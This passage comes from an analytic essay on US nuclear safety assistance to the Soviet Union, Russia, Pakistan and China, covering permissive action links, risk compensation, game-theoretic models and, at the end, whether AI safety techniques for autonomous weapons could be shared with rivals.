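Some people believed that the Bush-era programme ended in 2007, while officials were reportedly discussing a second phase with more helicopters and safety devices. Grotto and Hammer could not establish what became of it. The two governments stayed in contact. According to Dawn, senior American officials under Obama tried to meet Kidwai and his staff about every three months, without announcement, in cities from London to Abu Dhabi where they would not be noticed. The talks impressed the White House, but one official feared that Pakistan itself might collapse, a danger that "you can't handle with better training and equipment".

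In 2009 Finlay and Rojansky proposed a much larger effort modelled on Cooperative Threat Reduction, with a clear promise that it was not a first step towards disarming Pakistan. Some members of Congress wanted to attach conditions to American aid, such as access to A. Q. Khan, the scientist who had sold Pakistani nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had even less reason than Russia to accept conditions, since it was already rejecting ordinary audits.

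Meanwhile Pakistan built up its own system. A National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, set up in 2000, must agree before any nuclear strike, and the prime minister, as its chair, casts the final vote. At least two people, and perhaps three, must authenticate a launch code. A 2010 law allows up to 25 years in prison for leaking nuclear secrets. By 2015 the Strategic Plans Division had more than 25,000 people working on security and intelligence, according to one of its officials. In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Conversation with Gen. Khalid Kidwai* (2015), Kidwai told an American audience that nuclear security in Pakistan was "a non-issue". He invited them to check this with their own technical means, such as satellites, or take his "solemn word for it", but satellites can only show physical defences such as fences, not whether launch codes work or guards are loyal.

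Pakistan has since changed its control arrangements. In November 2025 it amended its constitution to abolish the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, who had held a seat on the National Command Authority. The amendment also created a commander of a new National Strategic Command, who must come from the army.

Six months before that, India and Pakistan had fought for four days. American officials had long feared that this kind of crisis would bring Pakistani weapons out of storage. On 10 May Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base at Chaklala, the district of Rawalpindi where Kidwai used to have his headquarters. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then denied that there had been one. A ceasefire followed the same day. The International Atomic Energy Agency later said that no Pakistani nuclear facility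 had leaked radiation. Pakistan evidently kept control of its weapons, but there is no public evidence that anyone tried to steal one or fire one without orders. The conflict therefore provides little information about how well the American fences or the Pakistani locks would work against such an attempt.

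## Why was China refused, and what decides whether help gets through?

Between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, China repeatedly asked the United States for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and never got it. American officials first cited the Nonproliferation Treaty, then worried about espionage, and never settled on a policy. In 1999 a congressional report on Chinese spying ended contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* puts more weight on the complexity of modern locks, which engineers can share only after years of working together. That is probably right about the locks, but politics was a large part of why the engineers worked together so little.

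### The request from Lop Nur

The earliest known request reached Washington through Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had inspected NATO's airfields two decades before. In 1982 he became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes a relaxed visit in which Agnew, who came as a private citizen, walked through the test tunnels and took home rocks for Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he passed the request on. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the treaty did not allow it.

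The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason to refuse China, because it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone, but that ban does not cover locks for them. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle, as it later was with Pakistan.

### Visits after Tiananmen

In June 1989 the Chinese leadership sent the army into Beijing to crush the protests in Tiananmen Square. Americans began to worry about who would control China's nuclear weapons if army units stopped obeying the leadership. PALs would have only partly solved this problem, as with a coup in Pakistan.

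A year later John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, took a small group to Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Three of the five visitors worked with American foreign intelligence, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew this. One of the three, Danny Stillman, went to China nine times in the 1990s, six of them after he retired in 1993, according to FAS's *CIA Blocks Book*. Ding reports that Chinese specialists repeatedly asked for help with PALs during laboratory visits between 1990 and 1999. Stillman wrote a 506-page manuscript about what he had learned, but a court allowed the CIA to block 23 sections of it, so some evidence about these conversations may still be secret.

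By 1994 the Americans knew that PALs were only one of the things Chinese weapons lacked. In a paper for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through careful handling. The warheads apparently could produce a nuclear yield if their explosive went off at a single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. A PAL fixes neither problem. Help with preventing a single-point yield would have been even more sensitive than help with locks, because it depends on the design of the warhead's core. China dealt with the lack of insensitive explosive on its own, and claimed to have demonstrated one in a nuclear test in July 1996.

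Hecker visited Mianyang, the home of China's main weapons laboratory, in October 1994. His hosts were particularly interested in working together on built-in weapon safety and security, and he recommended the subject to Curtis. The State Department limited the new exchange programme to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards. Most officials in Washington were worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

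Ding describes the American government as undecided about sharing PALs with China. That fits the 1990s better than the early 1980s, when the Energy Department plainly refused Agnew. But the undecided government kept PALs off the agenda, so the result for the Chinese engineers was much the same as a refusal.

### The protection that China did get

The exchange programme did give China some basic physical protection. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's work with China, describes the main project in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. In the summer of 1998, American and Chinese scientists fitted out a vault-like room at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory near Beijing, to show how to guard and keep count of nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans provided sensors, accounting software,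 and a computer to control entry and display alarms.

These were external measures, like those Washington bought for Russia, but the scale was much smaller and no money went to China. The two sides also planned to adapt a Sandia system for tracking nuclear material in transit, with work due to start in November 1998. Chinese weapons scientists took part in the demonstration, and the Americans hoped the methods would spread to the weapons complex. Hecker believes the cooperation improved security at every Chinese nuclear site, but he writes that the Americans are not sure how much the defence side adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

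### Locks, spies and a mistranslation

Some Americans feared that learning about PALs would teach China "to pick U.S. nuclear locks". That fear seems a little exaggerated, because China had fewer chances to capture an American weapon than the Soviet army had had in central Europe. A more likely danger was that explaining the lock would reveal something about the warhead around it.

The number of foreigners visiting key weapons laboratories also rose between 1988 and the mid-1990s, from 3,800 a year to 5,900, according to figures cited by PFIAB, a board that advised the president on intelligence. The number from "sensitive" countries more than tripled, from 500 to over 1,600, while the Energy Department's budget for catching spies kept falling. A former FBI official told the board that the scientists seemed naive about how China collected information.

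The Chinese had similar worries. They almost certainly noticed the intelligence specialists among their guests. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of earth tremors from mining, but the institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would help outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been.

Even when both sides wanted to talk about warhead locks, they did not always understand each other. Ding describes how Chinese experts once confused PALs with another system. Engineers who work together every week would correct such a mistake quickly, but it can go uncorrected during a formal visit with interpreters. According to Prindle, by mid-1998 the two sides had drafted a shared glossary for guarding and counting nuclear material, which the Chinese were still reviewing. Work on warhead locks would have needed a separate vocabulary.

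### How the Cox report ended contact

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American warhead for submarine missiles. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. It finished its report in January 1999, concluding that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The committee also wanted the president to report to Congress on Chinese espionage at least every six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons-Related Recommendations of the Cox Committee*.

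A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the head of the CIA that April, agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, which had probably saved it time. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised against ending scientific contacts, which it thought could be valuable for safety and command and control.

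It is much less clear that the exchange programme leaked anything. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) that "elaborate controls" had been in place from the beginning. Livermore was defending itself, but the dates partly support it. The informant came forward before the programme's first workshops, so the workshops can't have been the source of the W-88 information. The earlier, looser visits are harder to rule out.

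In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. By the time the case was resolved, American agencies and Congress were already discouraging contact with China, and Beijing had cut off the Energy Department's laboratories altogether.

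Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004. Hu Side, the former head of the Mianyang laboratory, was in favour, but the general in charge of China's warhead research wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", because the Cox report had persuaded them that only China had gained. The general had personal reasons for insisting. Many Chinese people believed the American accusations, and the scientists who had built China's bomb were now suspected of copying it, even by friends and relatives.

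Washington never sent the letter. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed resuming the exchanges with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Official cooperation on guarding nuclear material continued for a time through civilian institutes, but strategic competition has since derailed that too, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that still brings together experts from the two countries.

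### Ding's explanation

Before Ding, scholars mostly explained such help by what the giver stood to gain or lose. Steven Miller (1993) and Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou (1996) weighed the benefit of a safer foreign arsenal against risks such as appearing to reward proliferation. On this view, Washington refused China PALs because it thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

Ding thinks this leaves out the technology. A donor can share the idea behind a simple measure, and the recipient's engineers can work out how to build it. McNaughton could therefore tell the Soviet Union about coded locks through a speech and a few conversations. A modern PAL is harder to share because it is part of the warhead's electronics. Its makers have tacit knowledge about fitting and testing it that they could not convey in a speech, and the two sides' engineers would have to work together for a long time to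 pass it on.

They would also need that time to build trust. The donor's engineers must believe their questions and answers will not give away a warhead design, and the recipient's engineers must believe the device has no hidden function. Without earlier contact, a government that wants to help may have no safe way to do so.

Ding tests the argument on four cases, using 20 interviews and archival documents. He compares how complex the technology was and how much contact the two sides' specialists already had. The Soviet Union in the 1960s had little contact with American weapons engineers, but the lock was simple and the idea reached the Soviets. Russia in the 1990s worked with the Americans on complex warhead security after a good deal of contact. China and Pakistan wanted complex locks but had not had that contact, and neither received them. None of the four cases combines a simple measure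 with specialists who knew each other well, but few people would expect help to fail under those conditions.

### Does the explanation hold up?

The pattern fits, but there are only four cases, and the United States was the giver in all of them. American secrecy law and domestic politics were therefore present each time, so the comparison cannot show how much they mattered. A case with a different giver would help. Los Alamos suspected in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, and Hecker has found signs that the Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together in 1992. If the suspicion was right, Russia may have shared a complex lock after only about two years of contact, which would count against Ding's argument. But it was only a suspicion, and the Russian sources Hecker has reviewed mostly describe work on weapons science.

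Another difficulty is that locks became more complex over time. The simple case comes from the 1960s and the complex ones from the 1990s and 2000s, so another change in between, such as the Nonproliferation Treaty, might explain the difference. Ding's comparison of Russia with China avoids this problem because both cases date from the 1990s. China and Pakistan also received fences or sensors in the same years they failed to get locks, which supports his argument. However, fences are less secret than locks as well as simpler, and Washington might have withheld a simple device too if it had revealed enough about a warhead.

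Russia and China differed in more than contact. The Soviet collapse gave Washington an urgent reason to help Russia and left Russian institutes short of money and willing to accept help. Hecker went to China in 1994 expecting similar turmoil and did not find it. The older view can therefore explain the difference without any role for engineers, since help for Russia looked more valuable. Pakistan is the best evidence against this explanation. After September 11, American officials were about as frightened for Pakistan's arsenal as they had been for Russia's, yet they sent only external equipment, and Ding doubts that the law explains why.

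The Russian and Chinese cases are also more alike than they appear. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) did not cover PALs, and Russia built its own monitoring equipment with American advice. China asked for something that the United States had not agreed to discuss with Russia either.

The Cox report can explain why the exchanges stopped and why nobody managed to restart them, but not why all of China's earlier requests failed. By January 1999 China had been asking for PALs for about 17 years, and even the friendly officials of the mid-1990s had left them off the agenda. This timing favours Ding's explanation over the purely political one, that contact was growing until Congress panicked.

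The timing fits less well with the idea that China lacked contact. A Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos in 1978, ten years before American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked closely together. In 1988 the visitors included Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb. When Russia signed the WSSX agreement in 1994, the American connection with China was older than the one with Russia. Ding's argument is stronger if contact means joint work. American and Russian laboratories had 40 joint projects under way by September 1993, while the first joint projects with China began in 1997, after years of mostly tours, lectures and dinners.

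But Washington chose to keep the joint work with China small. In 1994 the same three American laboratories wanted to cooperate with weapons scientists in both Russia and China, and Curtis supported both efforts. The government approved a broad programme with Russia and a narrow, closely supervised one with China. Hecker says Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese warhead scientists as a result. If a government's attitude to a rival decides how much contact its engineers have, then contact is partly a result of the benefits and drawbacks that Miller, Feaver and Niou described, not a separate explanation.

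Ding's account is therefore more convincing about what kind of help is possible than about whether a government will offer any. Political approval came first in every case. It was nearly enough for sharing an idea, but to help with a device built into a warhead, Washington would also have had to let the engineers work together for years before it knew whether the result would be worth the risk. It was never willing to do that with China.

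The table below includes France, an ally, for comparison. There is no firm public evidence that any of these countries received an American PAL.

| Recipient | A rival of the United States? | Arms limits in force? | Shared | Withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Yes | No | The idea of a coded lock and some practice in using it | Locks, circuits and designs |
| France, 1970s | No, an ally | No | Safety information; hints about French warhead designs | American designs |
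| Russia, Cooperative Threat Reduction, 1992–2013 | A former enemy | In part: on long-range forces and land-based intermediate-range missiles | Railcars, fences, sensors and training | Measures inside the warhead; from 2003, help at most operational sites |
| Russia, WSSX, 1994–2005 | A former enemy | In part: on long-range forces and land-based intermediate-range missiles | Unclassified methods; joint testing of monitoring equipment | Warhead designs, software code and PALs |
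| Pakistan, 2001–07 | No, a distrusted partner | No | Fences, helicopters, detectors and training; possibly the concept of a PAL | PAL hardware and drawings |
| China, 1982–99 | Closer to a rival than a partner | No | Methods and some equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material | PALs and help with warhead safety |

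## Does a safer arsenal lead a rival to take more risks?

It could, because a government that trusts the locks on its weapons may be quicker to take them out of storage, assemble them and send them into the field. Each weapon it makes ready adds a small chance of disaster. Nobody has shown that American help had this effect on any country, but the possibility is the strongest objection to safety assistance without arms limits, since limits on readiness would prevent this.

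### Why a lock might be worse than a fence

In the 1960s, American generals came to accept permissive action links (PALs) because the locks let them spread their weapons out in a crisis. Opponents of telling the Soviets about PALs feared that doing so would lead to higher Soviet alert levels. Feaver (1992) likewise warned in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* that PALs could lead new nuclear states to adopt a more dangerous posture.

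Lee Feinstein applied the argument to Pakistan and India after September 11. In Feinstein, Clad and colleagues' *A New Equation* (2002), a collection of essays on American policy in South Asia, he proposed "Do no harm" as the guiding principle for American aid. He wanted Washington to keep withholding PALs. He accepted that they would make both countries' weapons more secure, but thought they would also make it easier to deploy the weapons regularly. He supported help with staff screening, exercises to find weak points, monitors for vaults and equipment for tracking warheads.

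Feinstein also gave priority to preventing accidents during road transport. In a crisis, Pakistan might drive assembled warheads over very poor roads. If one detonated, Pakistan could mistake the blast for an Indian first strike, and India could mistake it for the start of a Pakistani attack. His two positions are in some tension, since a truck that carries a warhead safely also makes the warhead easier to deploy.

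In another essay in Feinstein and colleagues' collection, Lewis Dunn extended the worry to all kinds of help. He thought any assistance would raise the recipient's "nuclear comfort level", which could make it more willing to build more weapons or deploy them in a crisis. If both India and Pakistan accepted help, each might also suspect that the other had gained more, and build weapons in response. He proposed concentrating on the early stages, when a country is making and storing weapons, and offering advice before equipment.

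That advice fits the distinction between external and integrated measures. An external measure such as a fence protects a weapon only while it is in storage, so improving the fence gives the owner a reason to keep the weapon there. An integrated measure such as a PAL travels with the weapon and is most useful once it has left storage.

### What happened with safer cars

Economists know this problem from road safety. In 1975 Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago studied the safety equipment, such as seat belts and padded dashboards, that American law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be about 20 percent higher without it, but Peltzman found no overall reduction. His figures over time suggested that the equipment had saved some people inside cars but that more pedestrians had died, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and drove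 less carefully. If safety assistance made a nuclear-armed rival less careful in the same way, the donor would be among those put at greater risk.

Later research mostly found a weaker effect. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. But in 2006 Clifford Winston and two colleagues found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among drivers in Washington State, apparently because drivers used the extra safety to travel faster.

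James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, reviewed the evidence in 2000 and suggested that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure only if they know about it, feel its effect, have a reason to behave differently and are free to do so. A PAL seems to meet all four conditions. A leader knows that the weapons have locks and so worries less about rogue officers, wants weapons that can survive an attack, and can order them into the field. Fire-resistant parts deep inside a warhead are less likely to change a leader's decisions, because few leaders think about them.

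The comparison with cars has limits. Millions of drivers make small adjustments every day and rarely suffer for them, but only a handful of leaders set a country's nuclear posture, and a single accident could destroy one of their own cities. The leaders therefore have a strong reason to be careful even with good locks. These differences also mean there will never be enough accidents to repeat Peltzman's study on nuclear weapons.

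### A worked example

Whether a lock on a nuclear weapon does more good than harm depends on how much it changes the owner's behaviour. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a state keeps 20 of its 150 warheads ready to use. Each ready weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of going off by accident or without orders, and the risk from the stored ones is small enough to ignore. The total risk is about 20 × 1/10,000, or 0.2% a year.

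A donor helps the state fit locks that reduce the risk to 1 in 50,000 per ready weapon. If the state keeps 20 weapons ready, the total risk falls to 0.04%. But if it trusts the locks enough to keep all 150 ready, the total is 150 × 1/50,000, or 0.3%, which is higher than before the locks were fitted. The break-even point is 100 ready weapons, five times the original number, because the locks made each weapon five times safer.

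In general, help backfires when the number of ready weapons grows by a larger factor than the risk per weapon falls. If N is the number of ready weapons and p is the yearly risk for each, the total risk rises when

N(after) / N(before) > p(before) / p(after).

Help is therefore safest for a state whose weapons are already on alert. If the state in the example had started with 140 of its 150 weapons ready, it could have added only 10 more, an increase of about 7%, and almost any working lock would have reduced the total risk. Russia in 1992 was closer to this case, with thousands of warheads on missiles and bombers. Pakistan in 2001 kept its weapons disassembled, so it had much more room to increase its readiness.

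The example also overstates the benefit of locks, because a PAL does not prevent accidents caused by fires and falls. If such accidents made up half of the original 1 in 10,000 risk, even a perfect lock could only halve the risk, and the break-even point would drop from 100 ready weapons to 40. A donor could raise it again by also helping with accident safety, but that requires engineers to discuss the warhead's internal design. The calculation also leaves out deliberate war, which a force on constant alert could start sooner.

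### What would happen without locks

The main reply to the objection is that leaders would deploy their weapons in a serious crisis with or without locks. Dunn, who raised the worry about comfort levels, himself said that concerns about security and control would not stop leaders in Delhi or Islamabad if they believed national survival required deployment. He also thought a nuclear exchange might begin with a breakdown of control during a conventional war.

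Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's arsenal, has said that however far apart Pakistan keeps the components, "the weapons will be ready to go in no time." *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis 2010) quotes this remark and argues that the weapons were largely secure in peacetime, but that a crisis with India would be much more dangerous. Units would suspend their normal procedures, and relatively junior commanders might take mobile missiles into the field.

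Crises can change the result of the worked example. Suppose that the state would assemble all 150 weapons during any crisis, and that it has a crisis lasting one month every year. Without locks, it has an average of about 31 weapons ready over the year, and the risk is 0.31%. With locks, even if it keeps everything ready all year, the risk is 0.3%, so the locks do no harm even if the owner reacts very badly to them. But if the state has such a month only once in ten years, the average without locks is about 21 ready weapons and the risk is 0.21%. Locks that led the state to keep all 150 ready would then make things worse again. (Both versions assume that a weapon is no more dangerous in a crisis than at other times. It almost certainly is, which favours locks.)

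A second reply is that a permissive action link (PAL) lets a government send out a weapon while keeping the code needed to fire it. The political scientist Vipin Narang points out in the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that some states may loosen control as a crisis develops because they cannot risk their forces failing when they need them most. If a state sends out complete weapons without locks, the officers who hold them can physically fire them. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that giving lower-level commanders this ability early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely.

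But a government has to be willing to withhold the code, and one that expects an attack on its headquarters may send the codes out with the weapons. Lewis thinks Pakistan might do this. He also doubts that Pakistan's own devices are PALs in the American sense. He concludes from published descriptions that they probably let a crew enter an arming code from the cockpit or the missile launcher, and that somebody with time and skill could bypass them. If he is right, Pakistan may trust its locks enough to send weapons out, even though they protect the weapons less than it believes.

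Lewis's greatest concern about American aid, though, was that it might frighten Pakistan into putting its weapons on alert. If Pakistani officers believed that working with Americans had revealed where the weapons were, they might move them early in a crisis to protect them from American commandos or an Indian strike. They might also keep a few assembled weapons off the books. Even fences and training could have this effect, so a donor cannot avoid the danger just by withholding locks, but it can reduce the danger by not asking where the equipment goes.

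### Safety devices that cause accidents

The argument so far depends on safety devices making each weapon safer. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear force. He argued that adding safety devices and backups makes a system more complicated, so its parts can interact in unforeseen ways. Backups that look independent may fail together. People who know they have a backup may also push the system harder, which is risk compensation within a single organisation.

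One of his examples is the 1968 bomber crash near Thule. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air there to watch the base's early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or communications had merely failed. This was meant to prevent a false alarm, but the bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the base, or if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders in the United States could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment. To them, this would have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack.

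Nobody has reported an accident caused by a PAL, and Sagan's argument doesn't quantify the risk that a new device adds. It is still a good reason to doubt the fivefold improvement in the worked example. Engineers who add a lock to an older warhead of a different design, with only general advice from abroad, are more likely to miss an interaction between the lock and the rest of the weapon than designers who fit it into a new warhead and test it for years. This favours letting the recipient's engineers design the device themselves, since they know the weapon.

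### Warheads before and after the help

If safety assistance encouraged risk-taking, one might expect recipients to expand their arsenals or raise alert levels after receiving it. The three main recipients acted very differently from one another.

| Recipient | Warheads at the start | Warheads later | Change in readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | Over 3,000 (1962) | Over 11,000 (1970) | Higher: from warheads in storage to armed missiles in silos |
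| Russia | Over 30,000 (1991) | About 4,400 in military service (2026) | Far fewer warheads deployed, but many still on high alert |
| Pakistan | 24 to 28 (2001) | About 60 (early 2008); about 170 (2026) | No known change in peacetime: warheads still apart from missiles |

The Soviet numbers are commonly cited Western estimates. The 2026 figures come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, since updated. They estimate that Russia also has about 1,020 retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, for a total of 5,420. In March 2026, US Strategic Command put Russia's military stockpile slightly higher, at about 4,600, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think 4,400 is closer.

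The Soviet arsenal more than tripled in eight years and moved to higher alert, which on its own supports the objection. But the Soviet Union was racing to catch up with a much larger American force, so a speech in Michigan is unlikely to have caused the buildup. It is also unclear when Soviet weapons got locks, or whether the American disclosures influenced that decision.

Russia's arsenal, by contrast, shrank by more than 80% after the help began, but this is no better as evidence, because it shrank mainly as a result of the Cold War ending. The United States cut its own military stockpile from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 3,700 without receiving any such help. Kristensen and his colleagues note that most of the worldwide reduction took place in the 1990s. Cooperative Threat Reduction also paid for dismantling missiles, so its effect on security can't be separated from its effect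 on the size of the force.

Pakistan is the most useful case because its arsenal was small, it accepted no limits and the help was only for security. James Clad, writing in the same collection as Feinstein, assumed that Pakistan had 24 to 28 weapons. By early 2008 Kerr and Nikitin put the number at about 60, so the arsenal roughly doubled during the American programme.

Pakistan's enrichment capacity can explain that increase without any effect from American security assistance. Kerr and Nikitin reported that Pakistan was making at least 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year and using 15 to 20 kilograms in each warhead. That is enough for five to seven new warheads a year, or 30 to 40 over six years, and the arsenal grew by 32 to 36. Pakistan seems to have kept building warheads about as fast as its enrichment plants allowed.

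Pakistan's arsenal kept growing after the Bush-era programme ended. Kristensen and Norris (2015), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated 90 to 110 warheads for 2011 and 110 to 130 for 2015. Kristensen, Norris and Diamond (2018), in a later *New Nuclear Notebook*, put the number at 140 to 150. Kristensen and Korda (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, expected about 200 by the late 2020s. By these estimates, the arsenal grew faster in the decade after 2008 than in the years of American help, probably because Pakistan was building new reactors to make plutonium.

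None of these numbers is very reliable. Pakistan publishes no count, so analysts divide the fissile material it may have produced by the amount they think each weapon needs. Lewis warned that the result could vary by a factor of three or four depending on the assumptions. Around 2010, outside experts usually estimated about 60 warheads, but a former Pakistani official put the number at 80 to 120. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from analysts correcting earlier estimates.

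In judging risk compensation, the readiness of a country's nuclear weapons matters more than their number. Kerr and Nikitin found no reports that Pakistan had joined warheads to missiles even during the tense months of 2001 and 2002, and as far as analysts can tell, it still keeps them apart in peacetime. Pakistan has developed the Nasr, a short-range battlefield missile that it would probably have to send to the front early in a war, but Dalton (2016) told the Senate that Pakistani officials described it as a response to the threat of an Indian conventional attack.

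China is a useful comparison because the United States refused to help it with locks. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025, and that it may have placed up to 34 of them on missiles or a submarine, after decades of storing warheads separately. India may also have begun to send a few warheads to sea. These cases show that a state can increase its readiness without American locks, but not what a state with no locks would do, because both countries could have built good locks of their own.

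Comparing arsenals before and after assistance can also mislead. Washington offered help where officials were most worried, often because an arsenal was growing or its owner was losing control of it. If an arsenal's growth prompted the help, the comparison would wrongly suggest that the help caused the growth. To settle the question, historians would need records showing what a government planned to do before it had locks and why it changed its mind.

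### Condemn, strike or assist

In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996), Feaver and Emerson Niou built a formal model of when a government should help at all. They start from the problem that the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, by denying countries access to critical materials, make it more likely that a country that builds the bomb anyway will have an unsafe arsenal.

The players are the United States and the new nuclear state, or proliferator. The United States can condemn the proliferator and hope that it gives up its weapons, attack it before it has a working arsenal, or accept the weapons and help make them safe. The right choice depends on American preferences and on the proliferator's size, friendliness towards the United States and tolerance for risk. A "purist" American government cares most about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, while a "pragmatist" is more willing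 to accept a new arsenal if it is safe.

The last factor is how far the programme has gone. Feaver and Niou distinguish four phases: before the country has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, and after full deployment. The phase also matters for risk compensation, because locks that arrive before deployment may remove a reason not to deploy, while a state with a fully deployed force has already made that decision.

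One analysis treats the contest between the United States and a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a signalling game, in which each side tries to infer from the other's actions what kind of opponent it faces. The game has more than one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone. North Korea does best in an equilibrium where the United States never attacks, whatever type of government it has, while the United States does best in one where North Korea never deploys its weapons, whatever type of state it is. Each side therefore tries to bring about the equilibrium it prefers. Offering help is risky for the United States because North Korea could read the offer as a sign that it will not be attacked.

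This problem mostly disappears with a large, established rival. By 1962 the Soviet Union could have retaliated against an American strike, and condemnation would not have made it disarm, so the United States could only help or do nothing. Moscow already had other reasons to believe that Washington was reluctant to attack, so an offer to explain weapon locks could hardly have revealed it.

### Does help reward countries for building the bomb?

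Critics of helping Pakistan also worried about the effect on other countries. After the 1998 tests, the United States and its allies imposed sanctions partly to show that countries would be penalized for building nuclear weapons. Less than a week after September 11, Feinstein (2001) warned in *U.S. Proliferation Policy and the Campaign Against Terror* that dropping this policy might send the wrong message to "fence sitters", countries that had not yet decided whether to pursue the bomb. He also feared that a large aid package would free Pakistani money for weapons, an objection also raised in the debates over Russia.

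Dunn worried about countries that had already decided against nuclear weapons. After the 1998 tests, Japanese officials had said with unusual bluntness that Japan joined the Nonproliferation Treaty on the assumption that no more countries would acquire them. If Washington accepted Pakistan's arsenal, such countries might ask what they had gained by forgoing their own. He suggested that American officials test each proposal by asking how they would react "if China did it".

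The charge is more convincing against the whole change in American policy than against the security programme. That change brought Pakistan relief from sanctions, billions of dollars in aid and the prospect of American arms sales. No government would build a bomb, at enormous cost and at the risk of sanctions or attack, to receive fences and night-vision goggles. It might build one to be treated as too dangerous to ignore, but Pakistan would have had that status without the security programme.

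The security aid did create a smaller incentive, because a country that gets money and attention when its arsenal looks vulnerable has some reason not to make it look entirely safe. Lewis thought Pakistani leaders might see constant American anxiety about their weapons as leverage in other negotiations. He recommended that Washington decide in advance when the assistance would end.

North Korea is the only country to have acquired nuclear weapons since the safety assistance programme in Pakistan began, and it had been working on a bomb long before 2001. This suggests that the assistance did little to encourage other countries to seek nuclear weapons, but the evidence is weak because an undecided country that was encouraged by it might have needed decades to act. Helping Russia or China does not raise the same problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already recognises both as nuclear-weapon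 states.

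## Which AI safety techniques could be given to a military rival?

In 2020 Jason Matheny, a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), called for a "permissive action link for AI". Congress had set up the commission to advise on AI and defence. Matheny worked there on cooperation with allies, which he discussed on the podcast Eye on AI (2020), but the original disclosures about permissive action links had gone to an enemy.

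The commission applied the idea to rivals in its final report in March 2021. One chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommends research on ways to stop unauthorized people from operating or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. The United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate". The chapter proposes this safety assistance without arms limits, since it also opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons. The commissioners thought that nobody could check compliance with a ban without reading each weapon's code, and that Russian and Chinese promises would probably be empty.

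NSCAI wasn't sure it had anything to share, and wrote in an endnote that it was "not clear" whether AI had an equivalent of the PAL, meaning a technology that makes unauthorized or accidental escalation less likely without also making the weapon much better at fighting. (NSCAI left both the endnote and the sharing proposal out of its web summary of the chapter.) That definition is a useful test for any candidate technique. Rules, procedures and simple locks mostly pass it, but the methods that might prevent the most accidents mostly fail.

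### What could go wrong

One kind of accident is an unintended engagement, in which a weapon attacks something its commander did not mean it to attack. People make this mistake too. A study that the commission cites found that misidentified targets caused about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan.

Rivals' automated systems could also escalate a clash by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) mentions the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when stock-trading programs drove a burst of selling that briefly wiped out more than a trillion dollars. Exchanges cancelled some of the trades afterwards, but a missile strike can't be undone.

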